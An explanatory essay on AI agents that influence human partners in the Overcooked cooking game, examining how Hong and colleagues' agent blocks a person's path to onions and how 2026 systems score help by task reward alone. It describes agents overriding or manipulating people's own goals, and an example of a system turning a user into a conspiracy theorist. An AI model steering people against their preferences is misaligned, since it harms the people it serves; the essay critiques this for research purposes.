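# Mistaking a human partner's different goals for poor play

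## Why the same deviation can be an error or a goal

Some AI agents share a task with a person, such as cooking in a simulated kitchen, and earn a score for what the pair achieves. Many of these agents adapt to whatever their partner does. Others act to change what their partner does, for example by blocking a path or placing an object within reach. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) describes a person who starts chopping tomatoes because they are nearby, although the pair would finish sooner if she plated the main course. To redirect her, the robot might put a plate next to her or stand between her and the tomatoes.

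That helps her if she was chopping because she hadn't noticed that plating was the better job for her. If she was chopping because she wanted a salad, the robot has got in her way, even though a score that counts only finished meals will still go up. Confusing these two cases is an old problem in research on inferring what people want from what they do, and the field has exact terms for it.

### Rewards, policies and planners

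Engineers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to favour actions that earn a higher score. A reward function sets the score by giving a number to each action in each situation. In a joint task, the designer writes this function, which is called the task reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, so it describes behaviour completely.

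Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write a person's policy as $\pi = p(R)$, where the reward function $R$ represents what she wants and the planner $p$ turns it into a policy. The planner includes her skill, forgetfulness, false beliefs and weakness for temptation. An observer sees only $\pi$, so he has to split it into $p$ and $R$ to learn what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone never determines how to split it.

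The same paper measures how far a policy falls short by its regret, the difference between the best attainable reward and the reward that the policy actually brings:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}$$

$V_R^{*}$ is the expected total reward of the best policy, and $V_R^{\pi}$ is that of the policy being evaluated. A policy can have no regret under one reward function $R$ and a lot under another. "Suboptimal" means earning less than the best attainable amount of a stated reward, so the term has no meaning until someone names the reward. A steering agent uses the task reward. If that reward leaves out something the people concerned want, it is misspecified, and the agent will compute a regret that doesn't correspond to any loss for them.

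### The noisily rational model

Reading a goal off behaviour requires some assumption about the planner. The usual one is that people pick better options more often than worse ones, and make more mistakes when the options are close. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person picks option $c$ from a set of options $C$, in its simplest form, as

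$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here $r(c)$ is the reward of the option and $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses. She picks at random when $\beta = 0$ and, in the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity, always picks the best option. An observer can also apply Bayes' rule to the formula to infer her reward function, since each choice raises the probability of the reward functions that made it likely. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by showing that it follows from assuming as little as possible about a person except that her reward is, on average, within some fixed distance of the best.

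*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns learning from people's comparisons of AI outputs, still treats the model as the standard account of human decision-making, but lets $\beta$ vary between judgements according to how reliable each is likely to be. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives two reasons to estimate $\beta$ carefully. Setting it too high is especially damaging to the inferred reward, and a fitted $\beta$ gives a workable approximation of many known biases.

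Fitting $\beta$ can't capture every pattern of choice, though, because $\beta$ is never negative and so no value makes a worse option more likely than a better one. Someone who consistently picks the lower-scoring option will get a fitted $\beta$ of zero, as if she were choosing at random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, similarly argue that human departures from optimal choice are systematic. Their example is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model may predict her next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what she values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that human motivation does not reduce to a utility function at all, because people also act on reasons.

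### Overcooked

Much of the research on human-AI cooperation uses the same game. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the cooking video game *Overcooked*. Two players move around a small grid with ingredient dispensers, pots and a serving area. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup gives both players 20 points. On every timestep a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of her. The players can't talk, so they learn about each other by watching. Hong and colleagues use a version that has tomatoes as well as onions. Under its standard rule every soup earns the same number of points, but in one variant a soup made only of tomatoes earns double. A player who keeps cooking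 by the standard rule is suboptimal in that variant, even though her actions are the same as before.

### Four explanations of an onion

Suppose the team is playing the tomato variant and the partner carries an onion to the pot. Under the task reward, she has lost the team points. She could have done it because of noise, a false belief, a side goal or an unseen constraint.

The simplest explanation for a deviation is noise. The human partner shares the task reward and knows the rules, but turned the wrong way by mistake. Carroll and colleagues show why an agent should plan for such mistakes when both players receive the same payoff. In their example, an agent that expects a perfect partner heads for an outcome worth 8, but the partner takes the wrong branch and they get 1, the worst result available. A helpful agent prefers plans that still work if the partner makes a mistake. It may also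 move the tomatoes closer to her, and she has no reason to object because she wanted tomatoes.

She may also have a false belief about the task that makes her act against her own goal. Perhaps nobody told her about the tomato bonus. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out that an action can be poor in the real world but close to optimal in the world as the person imagines it, as when a driver misjudges an icy road and skids. They had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. Their program first estimated how a player thought the controls worked, then inferred from each key press where she was trying to go, and took the action that would get her there. This helps the player without changing her goal. Giving her information can do so too. The method in *Assisted Perception* (2020) chooses what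 to show the user so that her beliefs end up as close as possible to the assistant's.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates users whose beliefs go wrong because they forget. Each user looks at an object in one room of a maze and then has to turn toward the matching object at the far end. Some of the more forgetful users go back to look again. The assistant learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone, remind moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful where to go. This is sensible, well-graded help, but it depends on the designers having given the assistant the location of the goal and built every user to want to reach it. If a user had gone back because she liked the room, she would have looked forgetful to the assistant.

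That user would have had a side goal, something a person wants from the activity that the task reward leaves out. The cook with the onion may like onion soup, or may be practising a route. Hong and colleagues created side goals on purpose while collecting training data. In some games they gave one player a small extra reward for moving ingredients onto counters and did not tell the other, who then played worse because she could not predict her partner. The player moving ingredients looks clumsy if judged only by soups, though she may be doing well by her instructions. When a partner has a side goal, the agent's reward is what needs correcting. She needs the agent to stop counting her onions as mistakes and work around them, or even hand her one. If she also cares about the team's score, she should decide how many points an onion is worth.

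Finally, she may face a constraint that the agent's model does not contain. Her controller may fail at the tomato dispenser, or someone may have told her to leave the tomatoes alone. The error enters the noisily rational formula through its denominator, which sums over the options in $C$. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who does not see this set may get it wrong. If the agent lists tomatoes among her options when she cannot get them, it will treat every onion she picks as evidence that she does not want tomatoes. With the correct set, which contains only onions, she picks onions with probability 1 whatever she wants, so her choice carries no information about her taste. Blocking the onions would leave her with nothing to do. The agent could help by fetching the tomatoes for her or, if it can, clearing the obstacle.

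People explaining someone else's odd choice give much the same explanations. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people why a character had walked to a donut shop when there was a nearer one. One wrote that the character did not know about the nearer shop, and another that he might like the one he chose better. Explanations by false belief and by preference both ranked above explanations by temptation.

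An observer can also make the opposite mistake and read a false belief as a goal. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. She therefore prefers the path that goes left. An agent that knows the grid does not wrap, and assumes she knows it too, will infer that she places a high value on the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead model her choices with a separate term for her own estimate of what comes next, which can be wrong without distorting the inferred goal. They prove that this recovers the goal given two axioms about how her choices relate to what she wants, so separating her goal from her beliefs depends on those assumptions as much as on the data.

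### Onions nine times in ten

An example with invented numbers illustrates the uses and limits of repeated observation. Tomato soup is worth 40 points and onion soup 20, and over ten soups the partner picks onions nine times and tomatoes once.

If she shares the task reward and is merely noisy, her chance of picking onions under the model is at most one half, and it equals one half only when $\beta = 0$. The likelihood of the observed sequence is then at most $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.00098. A noisy partner who picks tomatoes nine times in ten would produce the sequence less than once in a billion games.

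If she prefers onions, so that onion soup is worth 40 to her and tomato soup 20, then a $\beta$ of about 0.11 gives her a 0.9 chance of picking onions each time. The likelihood of the sequence is $0.9^9 \times 0.1$, or about 0.0387, roughly 40 times the highest likelihood that noise can produce.

The next partner wants exactly what the designer wants but wrongly believes that onion soup is worth 40 and tomato soup 20. The formula depends only on $\beta$ and the rewards as she sees them, and these are the same as before, so she also picks onions with probability 0.9 and her likelihood is also 0.0387. If the agent began with equal confidence in all three explanations, it should now put about 1% on noise, 49% on false belief and 49% on a side goal.

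More data will not help the agent tell a false belief from a side goal. After a hundred soups in the same proportions, the data are roughly $10^{16}$ times less likely under noise than under either of the other two explanations. But those two still predict the data equally well, so the agent's odds between them are the same as before the first soup.

This makes the designer's initial list of explanations very important. If the designer never thought of side goals and allowed only for noise and false belief, the same ten soups would make the agent about 98% confident that its partner is mistaken. That would look like a strong finding, but most of the confidence would come from leaving side goals off the list.

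Temptation makes it even harder to tell an error from a goal. Evans and colleagues had 50 people watch a character choose a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Under their model, which allowed for giving in to temptation, the probability that he preferred the café was 59%. Of the 50 people, 54% also thought he preferred the café, though the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Either way, they did not simply assume that he preferred the place he chose most often.

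The two explanations fit her behaviour equally well only while her belief stays fixed. If the screen showed the points for each soup, a misinformed partner would presumably switch to tomatoes, while one who liked onions would keep using them. Asking her might settle the question sooner. Methods that use only behaviour tend to assume either the person's goals or her beliefs in order to infer the other. Reddy and colleagues inferred people's beliefs from tasks whose rewards the researchers already knew, and they report that without known rewards the correct beliefs are usually too difficult to learn.

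The distinction matters because the same treatment doesn't suit both partners. By the task reward, nine onion soups and one tomato soup earn 220 points out of a possible 400, a regret of 180. Suppose the agent blocks the onions and the team serves ten tomato soups. The misinformed partner's regret falls from 180 to zero. The partner who likes onions was getting 380 out of a possible 400 by her own preferences and now gets 200, so her regret rises from 20 to 200. The agent records the same 180-point improvement in both games because it measures them by the task reward.

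## An Overcooked agent that steered people from onions to tomatoes

Hong and colleagues trained AI agents to steer human partners in the Overcooked kitchen. One agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions until she went for the tomatoes. The aim was to help people who play badly because of cognitive biases or a lack of information. Most earlier work on influencing people had assumed that people play close to perfectly, and work that dropped this assumption had used scripted partners instead of real ones.

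Hong and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, training their agents on recordings of two people playing together. They considered it potentially unsafe to let the agents practise on people, and they did not build simulated people because nobody can write down rules for every human bias.

### Combining moves from different games

For every action in every situation, the agent estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the future score it can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Each value has to agree with the values one step later:

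$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate score and $s'$ is the next situation. The discount $\gamma$, which Hong and colleagues set to 0.99, makes later points count slightly less. Because the equation ties each situation to the one after it, points from one recorded game can raise the value of a move in another if the two games pass through similar situations. Hong and colleagues call this stitching.

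Their example uses two games. In one, a player carrying a plate decides to fetch onions instead and leaves the plate on a counter. In the other, a player notices a plate next to her, gives up what she was about to do and starts plating soup. Nobody in either game deliberately passes a plate to a partner, but an agent that learns from both can work out that leaving a plate beside someone may get her to plate the soup.

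Suppose, for example, that in the game with the nearby plate, the player delivers a soup worth 40 points ten steps later. A situation with a plate beside the partner is then worth about $0.99^{10} \times 40$, or 36 points. Putting a plate there is worth almost as much, even though the player who did so in the recording was only getting rid of it. An agent that only imitated people would put plates down about as often as they did, without any purpose.

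Stitching can also go wrong when the agent greatly overestimates the value of a move that nobody made, because the recordings contain nothing to correct the estimate. Hong and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, a version of the method that lowers the values of actions missing from the data. This keeps the agent close to steps that people took but lets it put them in a new order.

The agent only has to learn from the recordings that people tend to pick up nearby plates, not why they do. One player may have realised that the soup was ready, and another may have thought that her partner wanted her to take the plate. Both recordings give the agent the same evidence that its trick will work.

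### New scores for old games

For each of two kitchen layouts, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games of 1,200 timesteps in which pairs of people played by the standard rules. The game is simple, so people often played close to optimally. Because the study was about how to improve poor play, the researchers added five games in which one player had the secret side goal of moving ingredients onto counters.

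The researchers then changed the scoring. In one layout, a soup now earned double if the human partner delivered it, and in the other, if it contained only tomatoes. The agents could still learn from the old recordings because the researchers relabelled them with the scores each action would have earned under the new rules.

Relabelling is a sensible way to reuse data, but it removes the players' own objectives from the record. A pair who had served onion soup for full points now appeared to have earned only half of what they could have. The player who had moved ingredients onto counters lost her extra reward for doing so. The researchers had told her to move them, but the relabelled scores gave the agent no sign that she was following instructions.

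Ten people then played alongside the trained agents. Hong and colleagues collected 30 games of 400 timesteps for each combination of layout and training method, or about three per person if everyone played equally often. One comparison agent imitated all the recorded play, and another imitated only the highest-scoring games. A third, according to Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game*, trained without the recordings by playing with a copy of itself.

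The same article reports that the offline agent and its partners averaged 220 points when human deliveries earned double, about 50% more than the best comparison. With the tomato bonus, they averaged 165, about twice as much as the others. These gains are large, but they come from only ten people.

In one game that Hong and colleagues illustrate, the agent puts a plate on the counter near its partner and leaves to collect ingredients for the next soup. The partner drops her onion, takes the plate and serves the soup. This helps the team because she is in a better position to deliver it. Science News reports that the researchers found no player passing a plate like this in the human games.

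It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from changes in what people did. If an ordinary soup was worth the usual 20 points, a score of 165 could come from about four tomato soups or about eight ordinary ones. An agent could raise the total by steering its partner or just by cooking faster. Stefanos Nikolaidis, a roboticist at the University of Southern California who was not involved in the work, told Science News that he wished the researchers had better documented how the method changed people's behaviour.

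### Standing in front of the onions

A plate on the counter is useful whatever the partner is trying to do, but guarding the onions wastes time once the partner has moved on. Hong and colleagues therefore built an agent that estimates what its partner is trying to do and then chooses its action accordingly.

They call this hidden quantity the partner's latent strategy, $z$. It is whatever currently determines her behaviour, such as her goal or her plan. A neural network called an encoder converts the last four states of the game into eight numbers that estimate $z$. A second network, the decoder, uses those numbers to predict which of the six possible actions the partner takes. The researchers trained the two networks together, so the eight numbers came to hold whatever helps to predict her next action. The values that guide the agent then also depend on the partner's strategy, written $Q(s,a,z)$,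 so the same position in the kitchen can call for blocking with one partner and ordinary cooking with another.

For this agent, the researchers recorded 20 new games in each of two layouts where players can get in each other's way. They told one player about the tomato bonus and told the other only that she was missing some information. This encouraged the informed player to try to influence her partner, and the partner to respond. The researchers wanted the recordings to include some successful influence because they were now testing whether an agent could adjust its influence to the person it was playing with.

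Science News reports that inferring the partner's strategy raised scores in Overcooked by roughly 50% on average. Another agent that also received a history of the game, but was not trained to represent the partner's strategy separately, did noticeably worse. In the game that Hong and colleagues illustrate, the agent blocks the onions while its partner seems to be heading for them, then returns to its own work once she turns to the tomatoes.

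They also hoped for a lasting effect. They suggest that if an agent blocks an ingredient for long enough, the person may stop going for it even after the way is clear. The agent would then have changed her strategy for the rest of the game.

This agent pays more attention to its partner than one that blocks everybody, but only to where the partner is going. A partner who heads for the onions because she has never heard of the bonus will make the same next move as one who likes onion soup, so the decoder can predict both equally well from the same eight numbers. Four states are also far too few to show a lasting preference. Even an agent with a full record of the partner's onion choices would face the problem from the ten-soup example, in which a false belief and a preference predicted the same choices.

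The agent's response to resistance makes this worse. Hong and colleagues describe an agent that first tries moving tomatoes near its partner. If she still heads for the onions, it may block her path. A stronger hint is reasonable if she missed the first one, but if she saw the tomatoes and walked past them, that is some evidence that she does not want them, and the agent responds by keeping her from the onions. When she gives up, the agent goes back to its own work, just as it would if she had learned something useful.

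### What made the players suboptimal

Hong and colleagues write that, under the changed rules, "humans who are optimizing the standard reward" behave "very suboptimally". A participant could therefore count as suboptimal just by continuing to cook by the standard rules, without being careless or biased. The researchers list this as a limitation, noting that in real applications people play suboptimally without anybody modifying the reward function.

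The charitable reading is that the participants had a false belief. They wanted points but did not know about the bonus, and would have switched to tomatoes if told. This is probably true of most people who agree to play a game for a study. If so, the agent served them by leading them to a better result by their own standards in a game where players cannot talk.

The other reading is that they wanted to cook by the standard rules and were good at it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, the first reading combines the bonus reward with a planner that lacks a fact, while the second combines the standard reward with a competent planner. Both produce the same policy. The charitable reading is more plausible given what one would guess about volunteers in a game study, but the agent had no access to that knowledge. Its inputs were its estimate of $z$ and 64 hand-made features, such as the relative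 positions of the other player, the nearest ingredients and the pot, and its only reward was the one its designers had written.

Neither the paper nor its appendix states what the ten participants were told. Hong and colleagues describe the human in these games as missing information about the reward function. Science News reports that participants did not know the rules about double points, and Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game* reports that nobody told them about the rules. So it is unclear whether the participants knew that a rule was missing, as the uninformed players in the recorded blocking games did.

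That detail affects how to interpret a participant who gives way. If she knows her partner has information she lacks, she has a reason to read a blocked path as a hint, and following it serves her own goal. If she thinks she knows all the rules, the agent is just in her way, and she may pick tomatoes because they are what she can reach. The players from whom the agent learned how people react to blocking were expecting hints. The agent's success with the participants would look the same whether they took the hint or gave up.

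### If one of them had wanted onion soup

Suppose one of the ten participants liked making onion soup and would have kept making it even after hearing about the bonus. Most of Hong and colleagues' measurements would have been the same. Each tomato soup she made would have added the same number of points. A record of her ingredients would have shown a switch from onions to tomatoes, and a picture of her turning away from the blocked onions would have illustrated successful influence just as well. If she had resisted for longer, her lower scores would have reduced the average and made the agent's result look weaker.

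One possible difference is that she would have gone back to the onions whenever the agent moved away. But someone who had never understood why the agent was standing there might do the same, so counting her returns would not show which explanation was right, though it would give the researchers a reason to ask her.

A better test would have been to announce the bonus after the last game and let everyone play once more with a partner that did not steer them. This would have been easy to run, and if anyone had gone back to onions, that would have been good evidence that they wanted onions.

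Researchers can also ask people which partner they liked. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, did this with 59 people in the same kitchen game. Each participant played a 45-second round with one agent, then a round with another, and said which she preferred. She did this ten times, twice in each of five layouts. McDonald and Gonzalez argue that people may care about how they reach a result as well as the result itself. A team score measures only the result. With this method, a participant whose agent kept blocking her access to onions could have said that she preferred a different agent.

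In another experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez let people control their partner. They had trained an agent whose reward included adjustable weights for delivering dishes, putting onions in the pot and plating soup. Participants could set each weight to "Discourage", "Neutral" or "Encourage", and they found their partners more effective and more enjoyable when they had this control. The same control would have been useful in the game where human deliveries earned double, because someone who disliked delivering soup could have set her partner to deliver more. From that setting, the researchers would have learned something about her preferences that her movements did not show.

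However, the settings control only which jobs the agent does itself, so they can't make it leave its partner's path clear. A vote for one partner over another is also hard to interpret, because a person may prefer an agent that gets out of her way even when she is making a mistake she would want to correct.

Steering may also change what the person wants, which complicates any test done afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can have this effect. In the kitchen, the onion lover might come to like tomato soup after making enough of it. She would then approve of what the agent had done if the researchers asked her at the end, even though she would have objected at the start.

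Carroll and colleagues give a starker example, in which an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracies. By his original preferences the first exposure is worth −100, but once he has changed, each further one is worth +100 to him. A system that adds up his rewards as he feels them at the time will convert him if it has more than two steps. Using only his initial preferences avoids this, but it would also lock in any preference that he would later have had good reason to give up. They compare eight ways of choosing among a person's past, present and future preferences, and find that each one either permits influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be practical. A survey after the last soup would therefore be much less informative about an onion lover whose tastes had changed than about one whose tastes had stayed the same.

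### The authors' warning

Hong and colleagues recognise that their own method could do harm, and call influence a double-edged sword. An agent that knows more than its partner can act as a coach. But an agent that lacks knowledge, "especially of human values and preferences", can make people do worse by pushing them to improve at the wrong objective. Their example is recommender systems, whose influence they blame for wasted time on social media and for polarisation. They call giving the agent "proper uncertainty" a crucial next step.

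The agent's encoder produces a range of possible values for $z$, so the agent was already uncertain about what its partner would do next. But the warning concerns uncertainty about what she wants, and the agent had none, because its reward was fixed before it met anyone. If it had considered even a modest chance that she valued onion soup, it would have had to weigh the harm of blocking her against the extra points. The two steering strategies would then have looked quite different from each other, because a partner can usually leave an unwanted plate where it is, but she can't get the onions she wants if the agent blocks her way.

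Micah Carroll, who works with one of the authors but was not part of the study, told Science News that blocking a partner's path could be seen as coercion. He wants people to be able to tell an agent which kinds of influence they accept. Someone might let it argue for a strategy but not force her into one. The onion lover could then forbid the agent to block her without explaining why, which would protect her even if it had misjudged her goal. The same restriction would also stop the agent from correcting a mistaken player who would have welcomed the correction, a drawback that some people would accept.

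Researchers have proposed uses for the method that differ in how much the agent must guess about a person's goals. Emma Brunskill, a computer scientist at Stanford University, suggested to Science News that an agent could learn from fitness apps how to nudge people to keep their New Year's resolutions. A resolution is at least a goal that the person has stated herself. Joey Hong, the paper's first author, suggested that an agent might learn to increase charitable donations. Someone who gives little may have forgotten to give or decided how much she can afford, and an agent rewarded for donations would push her in either case.

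Hong has since moved from Overcooked to dialogue agents. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes steering a conversation as a crucial ability for these agents. Unlike the Overcooked players, a person talking with a dialogue agent can say that she wanted onions.

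## Two 2026 systems that measure help by task score alone

Hong and colleagues warned that an agent that doesn't know people's preferences could push them toward the wrong objective. Two methods from 2026 are still open to that objection. Influence-Based Team Steering trains agents to cook with one or two people in the Overcooked kitchen. The other method is an assistant that only makes suggestions the user can refuse. Tests of both methods measured whether the score went up, and neither method's reward includes anything else the person might want.

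### Rewarding play that resembles a good team

Influence-Based Team Steering is meant to produce an agent that can cooperate with strangers, without needing recordings of people. It first trains five teams of AI agents in simulation. The teams earn points for cooking, plus two small bonuses. One bonus goes to an agent whose action makes a teammate more likely to do something useful within the next four steps. The other goes to teams that behave differently from the rest. This produces a pool of teams that pursue the same points in different ways.

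The developers then trained a neural network, the predictor, to tell the five teams apart. Its input is the last 20 steps of play: where the players stood, which way they faced, what they held and what they did. Its output is a probability $p_t(m)$ that the play comes from team $m$, and the five probabilities add up to one. Each team also has a quality score $S(m)$ between 0 and 1, based on how well it did in evaluation. The estimated quality of the current play, given the recent history $h_t$, is

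$$Q(h_t) = \sum_{m} p_t(m)\, S(m)$$

So $Q$ is high when the current play looks like that of a high-scoring team. While training with partners from the pool, an agent earns a steering reward of 0.5 times the rise in $Q$ over the next ten steps, added to the points from cooking. The developers train one such agent for each position in the team. A final agent then learns from the recorded play of all these agents and is the one that plays with people.

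Suppose the pool has only two teams, with invented quality scores. Team A passes ingredients along quickly and scores 0.9. Team B leaves ingredients on counters and scores 0.2. The agent's partner is like the player whom Hong and colleagues secretly told to move ingredients onto counters. The predictor assigns a 90% probability to team B, so $Q$ is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.9$, or 0.27. If the agent gets her to play in a way that raises the probability of team A to 80%, $Q$ rises to 0.76 and the agent earns a steering reward of about 0.25.

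It would earn the same if she had been leaving ingredients on counters because she misunderstood the game. Her side goal affects the formula only by making the play look like that of a low-scoring team. The predictor must also divide all its probability among known teams, so its output cannot show that she is doing something none of them did.

This assumption caused no trouble during training. Every partner in the pool had learned to earn points, so a low-scoring pattern really was a worse way to reach their shared goal. The assumption can fail only when the agent plays with a person, after it has already learned its habits.

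The developers knew that a badly chosen reward can backfire. In one test, they rewarded agents directly for handoffs, in which one agent puts an item down and another soon picks it up. In a three-player layout called Pipeline, where onions must pass through a long chain before they reach a pot, the average score fell from 105.1 without the bonus to 48.0 with it. Some agents got stuck passing items back and forth. The bonus for prompting useful actions raised the average to 155.5.

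They could tell that the handoff bonus had failed by checking it against the cooking points, but they had no similar way to check whether the cooking points matched what a partner wanted. They kept the steering reward small so that agents would not sacrifice points to pursue $Q$, but nothing stops an agent from going against its partner's preferences to score more points.

The developers' simulated tests have the same gap. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, play as an agreeable, an extraverted or a neurotic partner. The neurotic one hesitated and avoided risky handoffs, while the extraverted one took the lead. The new agent averaged 186.9 points with these partners, against 158.6 for the next best method. But the developers instructed all three to maximise the team's reward, so the partners differed in how they played but not in their goal.

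### Thirty people in the kitchen

The developers also recruited 30 people. Ten played alone with a machine partner, and the other 20 played in pairs with a machine as a third cook. Everyone played three layouts with the new agent and with two earlier ones, MEP and GAMMA, which are trained with a wide variety of simulated partners. Participants were not allowed to talk. They knew the rules and the objective and could practise for as long as they liked, so a false belief about the scoring is a less likely explanation for odd play than it was in the tomato experiment.

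In two-player Pipeline, teams with the new agent averaged 251.4 points, compared with 217.0 for teams with MEP and 173.7 for teams with GAMMA. In three-player Forced Coordination, a layout where players depend on one another to finish a soup, the averages were 479.1, 435.1 and 423.0, respectively. The developers report statistically significant differences for only these two of the six combinations of layout and team size.

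In this version of the game, players earn 3 points for each onion they put in a pot, 5 for picking up the cooked soup and 20 for serving it. A complete three-onion soup earns 34 points, so the lead over MEP in Pipeline is about one extra soup per game. The samples are small, but the advantage over GAMMA was consistent. The developers report a corrected p-value of 0.0039 for that comparison. If they used the usual two-sided exact test, a value that low with ten participants means that all ten scored higher with the new agent.

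After three games with each machine, participants rated it for fluency, trust, satisfaction and how evenly the team shared the work. They generally rated the new agent higher than the other two. In the three-player games, though, they trusted their human teammates more than any of the machines, and the developers acknowledge that better scores alone will not close this gap.

The ratings can capture some things that the score misses, such as a participant's frustration with a partner that kept getting in her way. But most of the questions were about how well a teammate worked, such as whether it was reliable and committed to the task, and none were about whether the participant had been trying to do something other than earn points. Low trust could mean that the agent had interfered with a side goal, or just that its movements were hard to predict. In the three-player games, one person's side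 goal can also lose the other person points that he wanted, so an agent that gave way completely to the first person would let the second down.

The developers acknowledge as a limitation that the learned patterns may not include the kinds of cooperation people would prefer, in which case the agent cannot steer toward them. But adding the missing patterns would not be enough. If a team that plays exactly as the counter-loving partner likes were added with a quality score of 0.4, the predictor would recognise her style more accurately, but the agent would still earn a reward for moving her toward the team with 0.9. For the agent to serve her, the quality scores would have to depend on what she values. The developers come close to this point when they discuss the effects on society, cautioning that such an agent could pursue the task reward at the expense of users' preferences. They want designers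 to test it against data on those preferences before using it outside the laboratory.

### Advice that the user may not follow

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that correct advice can leave a user worse off if she follows it only some of the time. This risk exists even though an assistant that only gives advice seems safer, since the user still makes every move herself.

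Their example has two decisions. Going left at the start earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced user goes left at the start, and would pick at random if she reached the second choice.

Now an assistant recommends going right both times, and she follows each recommendation with probability $a$. With probability $1-a$ she ignores the first one, goes left and gets 0.5. With probability $a$ she goes right and faces the second choice. There she either follows the advice and gets 1, or picks at random and gets 0 on average, so reaching that choice is worth $a$ to her. Her expected reward is

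$$\frac{1-a}{2} + a^2$$

This beats 0.5 only if $a^2$ is greater than $a/2$, so $a$ must be above 0.5. A user who follows 80% of the advice gets 0.74. One who follows 25% gets about 0.44, which is less than she would have scored alone. When she follows the first piece of advice, it leads her to a choice she is not equipped to make, and she then usually ignores the second.

Dieckow and Murena's assistant therefore plans around how the user is likely to behave, which is a real advance on assistants that assume she will follow their advice. In the example, it would recommend going left to anyone who follows less than half of its advice. If it is given her habits, it can't lower her expected task reward, because it can always suggest what she would have done anyway. If it isn't, it considers a range of possible users and updates their probabilities after each of her moves.

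Dieckow and Murena call the resulting advice "user-optimal", but the term refers only to the highest task reward that a user with her habits can reach. Suppose she went left because she likes what is there, which is worth 1.2 to her. If she follows 80% of the advice, her task reward rises from 0.5 to 0.74, but by her own values her reward falls from 1.2 to 0.88. She would probably refuse the first suggestion more often than that, but a constant acceptance rate makes her just as likely to accept a suggestion she dislikes as one she likes.

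### A landmark she would rather avoid

In Dieckow and Murena's experiments, a simulated user crosses a grid to a target. She gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and loses 0.01 for every step. Each user also has a "preference map", which makes some landmarks attract her and others repel her. Dieckow and Murena list preference among the reasons someone might not follow advice, along with mistrust, misunderstanding and incapability. In the simulation, however, the preference map affects only where she walks, and she gets no reward for staying away from a landmark that repels her.

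Suppose, using invented values, she takes ten extra steps to avoid a landmark. The detour lowers her task reward by 0.10, however much she values avoiding the landmark. If the assistant persuades her to take the direct route, the results are as follows.

| What avoiding the landmark is worth to her | Change in task reward | Change by her own values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| 0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
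| 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.40 |

On 20 random preference maps, Dieckow and Murena compared their advice with advice that assumes a perfect user. Theirs scored higher, especially when users rarely accepted suggestions. They also tested an assistant that learned about the user as it went along, on a map with strongly repellent zones. When the user accepted at most 30% of suggestions, this assistant did about as well as one that knew the user's habits from the start.

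In such cases the assistant may well do what she wants, because it learns which places she avoids and can plan a route she is more likely to follow. But it accounts for her reluctance only because she might refuse, so it protects her preferences least when she always trusts it. As her acceptance rate approaches 100%, its advice approaches the shortest route, even if that route goes through a place she hates.

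Her detour could still be a mistake. She may be afraid of something harmless and would be glad to get over it. The assistant doesn't need to decide whether it is a mistake, because it estimates her policy directly, without separating her goals from how she plans. Dieckow and Murena chose this approach so that it would also work for irrational users. It avoids a hard inference problem, but it leaves the task reward as the only measure of whether the advice helped her. They acknowledge that they have tested the method only in a toy environment and that it still needs testing with people.

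### Learning the reward from refusals

An assistant can instead try to work out the user's own reward. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, consider people such as architects, who can recognize a good design but cannot fully describe what they want. Their assistant aims to increase the user's reward without knowing it in advance. It assigns probabilities to possible reward functions and user biases, and updates them according to how the user reacts to its advice.

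In their model, she first picks the best option she can think of, then chooses between it and the assistant's suggestion using the noisily rational formula. If $\beta$ is 1, she accepts a suggestion about 88% of the time when it seems better to her by 2, and about 12% of the time when it seems worse by 2. Because her acceptance rate depends on how good the suggestion seems to her, a refusal is evidence about what she wants.

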